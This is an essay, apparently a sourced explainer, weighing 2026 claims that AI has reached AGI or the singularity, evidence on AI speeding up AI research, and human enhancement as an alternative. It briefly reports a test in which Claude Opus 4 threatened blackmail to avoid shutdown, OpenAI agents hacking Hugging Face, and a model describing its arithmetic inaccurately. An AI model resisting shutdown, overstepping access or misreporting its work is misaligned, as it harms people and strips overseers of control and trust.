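AI companies have mostly defined their goal without mentioning minds. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Autonomous" suggests goals, but a system could meet this definition without understanding or feeling anything. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that, for their contract, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could earn about $100 billion in profits.

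The podcaster Lex Fridman offered another financial test in March 2026, when he asked Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, how soon an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. "I think it's now," said Huang, who pointed out that Fridman had not said the company must last. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*).

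Huang made the claim again in September, this time about GPT-6 Astra. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that he no longer mentioned the billion-dollar company, and that the critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang, whose company made the chips that trained Astra, had a financial reason to declare success. Roytburg contrasts Huang's claim with a definition of AGI based on the mental versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, who can learn a new video game within hours. By that standard, the economist Basil Halperin told her, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier model, to move his old playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to watch over it for three hours.

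Halperin also suggested checking the economic version of the claim against real interest rates, which exclude inflation. If investors expected AI to speed up growth, these rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, and he attributes part of that to spending on data centres. But he also cites Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. Investors evidently did not see those releases as the start of a singularity, though they could be wrong.

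An economic definition is useful to investors and lawyers because they can measure profits but not understanding, but it is a poor guide to whether a system could start an intelligence explosion. The imaginary chip designer might start one even though it would fail the definition, since most paid work has nothing to do with chips. A system that could do every office job except AI research would meet the definition but might not start one. Executives also use "singularity" loosely. Soon after the attack on Hugging Face, Altman said on a podcast that we were now, so to speak, in the singularity, while Hassabis had said in May that humanity was in its foothills, according to Știrile ProTV.

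### Understanding and consciousness in today's models

Researchers can now look for something like understanding inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activated a representation of Texas, then used it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, its answer changed to Sacramento. The model had used an intermediate step, which is more than repeating a memorised sentence.

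The same study gives a reason to distrust models' explanations of how they work. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it got the answer, it produced a description of carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers found a satisfying explanation of the model's computation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

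Later in 2025 Lindsey inserted the pattern for a concept inside Claude models and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This suggests that the model has some limited access to its own internal states, but Lindsey did not claim that it showed experience. None of these results would change Searle's view, because his argument applies to every program, however complex its internal workings.

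Consciousness is harder to test because models learn from text in which people describe their feelings. A model could produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed features that are important in scientific theories of consciousness and checked AI systems for them. They concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. The reliability of their method depends on the theories, which conflict with one another.

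Amodei said in February 2026 that we don't know whether AI models are conscious. An opinion piece in Fair Observer cites this alongside Musk's announcement that 2026 is the year of the singularity, and suggests that the decisive moment in human history has come. Amodei's uncertainty is not evidence for that, since even a conscious model could be too weak to improve itself.

*黄仁勋再批AI已拥有自主意识论* (宪瑞, 2026) reports that Huang told Axios in July that claims of AI consciousness were made up. Axios' account of the same interview, *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), doesn't mention consciousness, but quotes him calling predictions of human extinction and mass unemployment "complete nonsense". He also warned that such fears could lead governments to restrict AI, which would hurt Nvidia's sales.

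On Joe Rogan's podcast, Huang discussed a test in which Claude Opus 4 had threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. According to Wccftech, he thought the model had probably learned this from a piece of text. That explanation is reasonable, and it doesn't require the model to have been afraid. But it doesn't make the behaviour safe, because a model that learned blackmail from text could still carry it out.

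## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

### The declarations of 2026

In 2026, three of the best-known people in AI said that the singularity had begun or was close. In January, Musk called 2026 "the year of Singularity", and in May, Hassabis said that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity. On 25 July, days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had been waiting for this all his life and expected it to be "hugely positive".

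In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complained that none of them had said what they meant. He tried several definitions and thought AI met none of them. He argued that technology has not escaped human control, because people can still switch it off, and that nobody has merged with AI through an implant. To test AI against Good's definition, a machine that surpasses any person, he used ten tasks from a bet he had made about 18 months earlier. By his count, AI could do at most two. He thought Hassabis's term "foothills" was safer.

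OpenAI's later pauses support Marcus's point about switching AI off, but doing so only helps once somebody notices a problem. On 20 July, about a week after the attack, OpenAI shut down the service its agents used for training.

Whether the claims hold up depends on which of Yudkowsky's three meanings of "singularity" is used. If it means accelerating change, Altman was right, but someone could have said the same in any recent decade, and Kurzweil, the best-known member of that school, still puts the singularity in 2045. If it means an event horizon, Altman contradicted himself by predicting that what lies beyond it will be good for the world. The agents that failed to match expert researchers this year also fall short of the superhuman minds Vinge envisioned. Measurements can test only the third meaning, an intelligence explosion. ABC News described the singularity similarly, as a threshold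 at which the technology can improve itself.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic publishes the most direct measure of how much AI contributes to AI research. It rates research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation, from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude reached AL4 on 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy the solution to reach AL5.

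Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the result the "clearest indication yet" that AI can speed up the development of later models. But Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the true figure could be higher, or lower if people spend much of the time they save on checking.

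OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of an automated research "intern" by September. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the people's. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

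These figures measure effort, and an agent can work for eight hours and still fail. OpenAI also had an AI system classify how often agents succeeded at real tasks. The success rate generally rose between January and July, but on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record high, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown considerably. It didn't expect the overall pace of progress to match any of these numbers.

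*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. So the company was not simply boasting, but its figures still have not been independently confirmed. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on this subject as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from the companies.

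### Two measures from outside the companies

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's January 2026 table, the doubling time since the start of 2024 was 89 days. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and later estimates of the doubling time were about four months, which is still a clear acceleration.

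It is hard to tell whether the acceleration continued through 2026. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, but says its tasks can't measure reliably beyond that. The current tasks couldn't distinguish a stronger model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 200-hour horizon.

Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on more than 40 tests, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 458*. Because the tests overlap in difficulty, Epoch can put models from different years on one scale even when the early tests have become too easy. By Epoch's estimate, the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. AI agents can hardly have started that acceleration, because Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, ten months later.

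Since then the index has risen steadily. Epoch's September figures show a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rate of about 16 points a year. Agents became part of daily work at the laboratories during those months, so a strong feedback loop should have begun to make the index rise faster. Ordinary variation between models could hide a weak one.

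### Faster work and a rising rate

Suppose a laboratory's models improve by 15 points in one year. It then buys tools that double the speed of its research, and its models improve by 30 points every year after that. At a second laboratory, each year's gain is a third larger than the last, so its models improve by 15 points, then 20, then about 27, then about 36. After four years the first laboratory is ahead by 105 points to 97, but after six it is behind by 165 to 208, and the gap keeps widening. Only the second laboratory has the kind of loop that Good described, because its rate of improvement keeps rising, though for several years its results would look less impressive.

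A self-sustaining loop must also produce rising gains without added resources. If the second laboratory hired more people and bought more chips every year, those could explain the increase.

Marcus drew a similar distinction in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, his response to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how Claude contributes to its own development. He argued that the company had shown only faster coding, entirely under human control. Anthropic's own figures are smaller the more directly they measure the pace of AI development. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. In September Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its overall pace that it could attribute to AI.

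Even the survey figure is probably too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an Anthropic risk report, cites earlier research showing that people are bad at judging AI's effects on their own work. The review also warns that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A company that watches only for full automation could therefore miss the acceleration.

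### How strong the loop would have to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their definitions because people use it to mean different things. According to a METR note (2026) by two of the paper's co-authors, some people mean any feedback from a model's abilities to its improvement, while others mean faster-than-exponential growth or improvement with no people involved. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of people, chips and every other outside input stopped growing.

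Their loop runs through algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. For example, better algorithms have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model of 2019, about 700-fold in seven years. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

- The return to research is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled every year, which gives a value of 1.
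- The effect of better algorithms on ability is about 6.5 ECI points each time efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7.
- The effect of ability on research is the proportional increase in research effort that one more ECI point brings. Nobody has measured it well.

Growth accelerates if the product is above 1, but if it is below 1, growth slows once outside inputs stop growing. This is the same boundary as p = 1 in the growth model for thinking machines. To reach it, each ECI point has to add about 15 per cent to research effort, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is roughly 1.

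To estimate what a point adds now, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made programmers faster. If it now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, each of the 16 points added about 9 per cent, compounded. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them about nine times as productive.

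The result depends heavily on the figures used. The table repeats the calculation with two other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Figures used | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' own | 15% | 9% |
| Productivity gain of 1.4 to 2 times, from METR's survey | 15% | 2–4% |
| Algorithms improving tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |

The loop is far below the threshold according to METR's survey, but above it according to the estimate of tenfold yearly improvement, which covers the whole process of building a model. The 9 per cent figure may also be too high, even apart from people's optimism about their own productivity. Research effort includes experiments as well as researchers' labour, so making researchers four times as productive does not quadruple the total.

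The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which agents improved greatly. If AI had made staff 1.5 times as productive after the first ten points and four times as productive after all sixteen, each of the last six points would have added about 18 per cent, and the loop would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. In their METR note, the two co-authors say such an acceleration could be both long and rapid.

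### Computing power and other limits

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about a tenth of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to the final training of its models, and most of the rest went to experiments. If each idea needs a large experiment, a million copies of a good researcher would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

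OpenAI tightened its rules for working with Astra on 7 August, and the response showed how much demand there is for chips. Over the following week, the computing power devoted to Astra-class training fell by 59 per cent. Researchers quickly moved most of the freed computing power to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. They evidently had useful experiments waiting for chips.

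Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they make much difference. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model in which ability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and computing power. With 100 units of computing power, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further adds nothing without more computing power. The real dependence on computing power may be much weaker, since researchers may have looked for large-scale improvements only because they expected to have more chips.

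An acceleration could also be real but short, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two steps in training a model use equal amounts of computing power, and AI finds a way to do one of them with a tenth as much. The total falls to 55 per cent of what it was. Even if that step needed no computing power at all, the total would only fall to 50 per cent, so progress stops unless AI can improve the other step too.

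They also suggest that models might improve quickly only at tasks that a computer can easily check, such as writing faster code, and more slowly at most paid work. An intelligence explosion confined to such tasks might solve famous mathematical problems while hospitals and building sites worked much as before.

Revenue from better models could loosen some of these limits by paying for more chips. The calculation above leaves out this loop, which strengthens the whole system but is delayed by the time needed to build data centres. Local opposition can also slow it down. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that companies cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

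### The autumn's argument

In September, the technologist Ramez Naam reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The METR survey figures in the table suggest it would have to be about three and a half to seven times stronger.

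*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published on Noahpinion, summarises the debate that followed. Naam read OpenAI's data as showing that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, and he saw no sign that progress was speeding up. OpenAI did report rising success rates, but its agents still needed help with most half-day and full-day tasks, which fits Naam's first point. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accepted that AI progress had accelerated, but argued that each unit of progress now costs more.

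The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued the opposite, using mathematics as his example. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by his account one has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize from a foundation. He expects AI research to change as suddenly, because it also rewards persistence with many small ideas. The comparison is strongest for improvements that a quick experiment can test, and weaker for ideas that only work at full scale, because testing those requires a data centre and checking a proof does not.

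Newer evidence from Anthropic favours Patel's side. Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that the company acknowledged in the autumn that its current pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. METR studied unpublished Anthropic data and the company's internal version of the ECI. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of an acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration was due to AI.

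If both statements describe the same acceleration, Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the original, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is slightly less than a doubling due to AI, which Anthropic had not found in September. It is the best evidence so far that AI has affected the pace of progress as well as the amount of code. But both figures are uncertain, and outsiders can't check the data behind METR's guess.

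Woodhouse concludes that Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But the definition Raj reports requires a model to build its successor fully autonomously, and in August no part of Anthropic's research had reached that level. A doubled pace could also come from a single large improvement in tools. To show that self-improvement sustains itself, the next generation of models would have to raise the pace again without more chips or people.

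### Old forecasts and new ones

Predictions of the singularity have been around long enough for some to expire.

| Forecast | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky in 1996: the singularity | By 2021 | Missed |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open; right that it would not come before 2005 |
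| Kurzweil: a machine that matches people | By 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity, through a merger | 2045 | Open |
| OpenAI: an automated research intern | By September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |

Good gave a probability rather than a firm date, so one miss doesn't prove that his estimate was unreasonable. Vinge deserves some credit for the early end of his range, since enthusiasts at the time regularly promised thinking machines within a decade or two. But that range ends in barely four years. Kurzweil's record is harder to judge. In 2010 he scored his own predictions as 86 per cent accurate, but some independent assessors gave him much lower marks. His 2029 forecast looks far more plausible now than when he made it in 1999. The merger he expects by 2045 depends on brain implants, which do not yet let anyone communicate faster than a good typist.

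Today's experts still tend to give later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, expected it around 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, said 2047. In a July copy of Metaculus's forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system was October 2032. The definitions differ, so the two groups may disagree less than the dates suggest. The Institute says recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

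Human-level AI could also arrive on any of these dates without an intelligence explosion. In a METR study from August 2025, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI's effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

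### What would settle it

The most useful measurement would be how long algorithms take to improve threefold, with research staff and computing power held constant. If successive improvements took 12 months, then nine, then seven, AI would be speeding up its own development in a self-sustaining loop. The loop would be weakening if they took 12 months, then 16, then 21, no matter how much of the work AI was doing. Three improvements on narrow coding tests could still reflect a temporary speedup, so the same pattern would have to appear in broader abilities.

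Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips just to run an experiment, but a chip shortage or a legal limit on computing power could create similar conditions by accident. If progress kept accelerating for several generations of AI systems while computing power stayed level, the case for a runaway would be very strong. A slowdown as soon as the chip supply stopped growing would mean that outside inputs had been driving most of the earlier pace.

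A laboratory could run a smaller test now by randomly giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then comparing how much their research improved the next model. This would directly estimate the effect of a model's ability on research, which Cunningham and colleagues had to leave open. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the effect was rising towards the threshold.

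Ruling out a runaway is harder than detecting one. The strongest evidence against it would be if AI did nearly all of the research, at AL5, and each improvement still took longer than the last. Even that would apply only to the methods then in use, since a new kind of model might be easier to improve. CSET warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to rule out in advance, or even to detect.

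Outsiders can't yet do the calculation for any laboratory because they don't know how fast its total research effort is growing. In July OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it didn't say what the share was. The increase would greatly change the calculation if the share had reached 50 per cent, but hardly at all if it had reached only 1 per cent.

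## Which route is safer, and who would gain from it?

Nobody can rule out a runaway in AI research, so it matters whether people could reach greater intelligence by a safer route. Supporters of augmentation think they could, because an enhanced person would already have human values, including concern for other people. The developers of a machine mind have to instil that concern, and they don't yet have a reliable way to check that they have succeeded.

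### Vinge's doubts

Vinge did not accept this argument in 1993, for two reasons. He thought that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite", and that some human values are dangerous. Evolution has taught people to treat competition as deadly, he wrote, although in the modern world losers can usually copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. He thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one "based on fang and talon".

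The second doubt is weaker than it seems, because evolution also gave people their affection for one another. A mind that evolution didn't shape might lack both the aggression and the affection. Today's AI systems also learn from text that people wrote, so they are not built from nothing.

Vinge also wondered whether values would survive great enhancement. He thought a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing to avoid repeating itself, and he asked what fellow-feeling the later being could have with the person it had once been. The claim that enhanced people would keep their human values therefore becomes less convincing as enhancement moves from slightly cleverer people towards strong superhumanity.

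### Merging as protection

Musk and Altman claim that merging with machines would protect people from machines that are coming anyway. Altman expects conflict between two species that both want to dominate. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes him calling instead for people and machines to form a single team that looks after all its members. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *I love those who do not know how to live* likewise says it is hard to see how people will keep their grasp on the world unless man and machine fuse faster.

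A merger would protect people only if the human half kept some influence. Suppose the two halves contribute equally at first, and the machine half then doubles its capability every four months while the brain stays the same. The human share falls to 11 per cent after one year and 1.5 per cent after two. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, expected the available enhancements to let people keep up with AI for a few weeks or months at most, after which he thought a combined human and AI would basically be an AI system.

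The person might still set the goals or hold a veto, as a minister directs experts who know far more than she does, but using a veto takes time. Vinge argued that any built-in rules strict enough to control a superhuman mind would make it less able than a mind without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous version. Competition would also work against a partnership that had to wait for a slower human to approve each decision.

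Control of the link is another problem. A link that lets a person think with a machine has to carry signals both ways, so whoever controls the machine gains access to the brain. A passage in *We have to Upgrade* argues that nobody should let an AI they don't trust read and write to human brains, and that an AI that wanted to help could understand people well enough through speech. The merger would escape this dilemma only if it made the AI trustworthy, which a faster connection doesn't do.

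EA Forum's *Brain-computer interfaces* records an argument that these devices could also make a lasting totalitarian government much more likely. A government that could read minds might find its opponents before they acted. The same ability could help control AI if American and Chinese leaders used it to prove they were being honest with each other about a treaty.

The interfaces would also have to arrive before superintelligence. Bostrom thought it unlikely that healthy people would use them widely any time soon. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* quotes his list of risks, which includes infection, bleeding and electrodes that move. He also cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. Musk called 2026 the year of the singularity, but his company is still testing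 the interfaces he offers as protection, and only on patients.

### Torres on who would merge

On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools "to augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. In July, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) contrasted this with his earlier statements. Altman had told The New Yorker in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merger was uploading brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. Torres adds that Altman has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies.

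Torres distinguishes technologies that help people as they are, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, from technologies that would turn them into something else. Uploaded minds would have no bodies, would not age, and could share memories until the boundaries between individuals broke down. Torres regards such minds as a new species, so a merger of this kind would replace humanity rather than save it. Altman could reply that an upload is the same person in a different form, but philosophers disagree about that. The criticism applies less well to a modest implant, which would leave its user's body and most of their thinking unchanged.

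Torres also asks who would own the computers that these minds ran on, and predicts that the technology oligarchs would never let the masses join them. Ownership would matter because an uploaded person would depend on the computer's owner to keep existing. The prediction about access is much less certain, because companies usually want more customers, and by Torres's figures ChatGPT has 900 million weekly active users. But even a short period of exclusive access could create Vinge's elite, if the first people to merge could use their lead to keep others out.

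Torres thinks the merger has already begun, with students handing over their thinking to chatbots. At the end of 2025, Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew a classmate who had used AI to write an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. A few well-known cases could have produced that response, so it doesn't show that two-thirds of the students had done it themselves. Even so, students who stop practising critical thinking will be less able to judge a machine's answers, which would weaken what people contribute to any partnership with machines.

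### Why some who fear AI want smarter people first

Some of those most afraid of machine minds now want to raise human intelligence first, mainly through biology. Yudkowsky is the best-known example, though he founded the Singularity Institute to build a machine mind. He compared human and machine minds in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He repeated his point that an AI, unlike a brain, could rewrite itself, and warned that its intelligence might therefore jump suddenly.

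He illustrated the danger with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more fissions, and the reaction doubled in intensity every two minutes. It was slow enough to control only because a small share of the neutrons appeared about ten seconds late. Without those delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

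Human enhancement would also be slow, because each generation of enhanced children would have to grow up before it could improve the next. This would give people time to notice mistakes. An AI that could rewrite and test itself in an afternoon would not have this delay.

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought researchers should work out how to make AI safe before anyone built it. He did not want to rely on restricting supercomputers, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". He has since lost confidence in the researchers and doubts there is enough time. According to a footnote quoted in a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he and Nate Soares, president of MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), believe people should not try to align AI at their present level of ability, but should become smarter first. In May 2026 MIRI wrote that catastrophe was the most likely result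 if anyone built superhuman AI with present methods, and pointed to widespread calls for an international ban.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain their reasoning in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alchemists often believed they had found a way to make gold, because they couldn't tell a real method from a convincing idea. AI researchers may be in the same position, except that a mistake could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves.

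Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned", since even the cleverest share the basic social motives of everyone else. Their plan needs only modest enhancement, because the enhanced researchers would have to design a safe superintelligence rather than become one. This avoids Vinge's worry about minds that outgrow their origins, but not his worry about human nature. Theodore Kaczynski, for example, entered Harvard at sixteen and became a mathematician before he began sending bombs. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab, but they think the problem is manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic to start with, enhancement is slow and the institution has good incentives.

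A passage in *New cause area human intelligence amplification* argues that superintelligent humans might be even more dangerous than AI because of their emotions and tribalism, and that people should build a safe AI first and use it to develop enhancement. But advocates of enhancement want smarter researchers because they doubt that today's researchers can build a safe AI.

### Which technology should come first?

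In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom examined whether smarter people or thinking machines should come first. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* summarizes his principle of "differential technological development" as slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones. Cognitive enhancement is hard to classify because smarter people would probably build AI sooner but also be better at learning to control it. Bostrom thought the second effect was likely to matter more. Researchers can improve AI by trial and error, but they may have only one chance to control a superintelligence, so they need foresight.

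Suppose superintelligence is 20 years away and a way to control it is 30 years away. If smarter researchers do both kinds of work twice as fast, superintelligence takes 10 years and control takes 15, so superintelligence still arrives first. If they speed up work on control threefold but work on AI only 1.5-fold, because AI also needs chips, control takes 10 years and superintelligence about 13. Control arrives first in this case only because work on it sped up more than work on AI.

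Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, thinks that difference exists. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, written as tsvibt (2025), he argues that good outcomes need more new ideas than bad ones, just as curing a patient takes more knowledge than cutting one open. He adds that millions of geniuses could cure diseases and make other advances, which would leave people with less reason to gamble on AI. He also argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI, and that the present level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help. A critic could reply that lowering intelligence would reduce the danger, since less intelligent people would probably take longer to build a dangerous AI.

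He also hopes that smarter AI researchers would understand the danger and stop. But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement on extinction and continued to build more powerful systems. This suggests that people can understand a danger and still help create it, especially if they expect that a rival will create it if they don't.

Bostrom was less sure about brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and running a copy on a computer. *Superintelligence 27*, another set of notes from the online reading group, summarises his analysis. An accurate copy would have human values, but a copy good enough to do useful work might not be accurate enough to preserve them. Work on emulation might also produce an AI that borrowed some of the brain's design without its values. Even if emulation succeeded, someone might later build an AI that surpassed the copies.

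That second transition could cancel the benefit of the first. Suppose, with made-up figures, that going straight to AI carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, while emulation carries a 10 per cent risk and the later move to AI carries 15 per cent. The chance of surviving both steps is 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent, so the total risk is 23.5 per cent. The emulation route would then be more dangerous overall, even though its first step carries half the risk of going straight to AI.

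### Time, consent and inequality

A child conceived in 2027 through improved genetic selection would be 25 in about 2053. Even if human-level AI took until 2050, as the median expert expected, the first enhanced researchers would only just be finishing university. Yudkowsky and Soares say that governments must first shut down frontier AI development, and that the enhanced researchers would then need years or decades. Their plan therefore requires a ban far longer than any pause AI companies have accepted.

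Nobody knows how much enhancement is possible, either. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compares approaches in a table, but repeatedly says that the numbers are made up. *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* discusses the argument that human intelligence might have plenty of room to rise, because breeders have produced chickens 40 standard deviations away from their wild ancestors. A critic asked why intelligence should behave like a chicken's weight and not like running speed, which the mechanics of the body limit. A defender of the argument conceded that the birth canal and the brain's energy use would impose limits long before such extremes.

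Consent is simpler for implants than for genes. In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine profile of Noland Arbaugh, Vance points out that the first Neuralink patient would by definition get the worst implant the company would ever make. Arbaugh could weigh that and accept it, but a child can't consent to having its genes chosen or altered by its parents, and might pass unexpected harm on to its own children. Most of the important choices parents already make for their children are easier to reverse.

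Inequality depends on how many people get access to enhancement. Benson-Tilsen argues that widely available enhancement would help a moral majority restrain dangerous people, whereas restricted enhancement might let a minority escape control. A calculation with IQ scores, which have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, illustrates how much access matters. Suppose a treatment raised every recipient's score by 15 points, which no existing method can do.

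| Access, per million children | Children above 145 | Share who had the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,350 | – |
| 1 per cent of children | 1,564 | 15% |
| Everyone | 22,750 | 100% |

If only 1 per cent had access, there would be 16 per cent more exceptionally clever people to work on AI safety, and treated children would make up 15 times their expected share of that group. If everyone had access, the number of exceptionally clever people would rise almost 17-fold without favouring any family. An IQ above 145 doesn't make someone a great scientist, but the same arithmetic applies to other abilities that follow a bell curve. An expensive treatment for a small elite would add little to the supply of researchers and create the class division that Vinge feared.

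### Who gains at work?

Most people will face the choice between the two routes at work before brain enhancement is possible. In 1993 Vinge predicted that automation would replace increasingly high-level jobs, and that only a shrinking elite would do truly productive work. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks this outcome depends partly on what engineers try to build. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that a machine designed to imitate a worker can replace her, so she loses the power to demand a share of what it produces, but a machine that helps her do something new can make her more valuable, because her employer still needs her.

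Brynjolfsson imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had automated all the work of ancient Greece. People would have had plenty of pots and tunics without working, but no antibiotics or aeroplanes. Most of the later rise in living standards came from doing new things, not from doing old tasks with less labour. The example is a good warning against merely copying existing jobs, but it doesn't apply to Good's ultraintelligent machine, which could also invent antibiotics.

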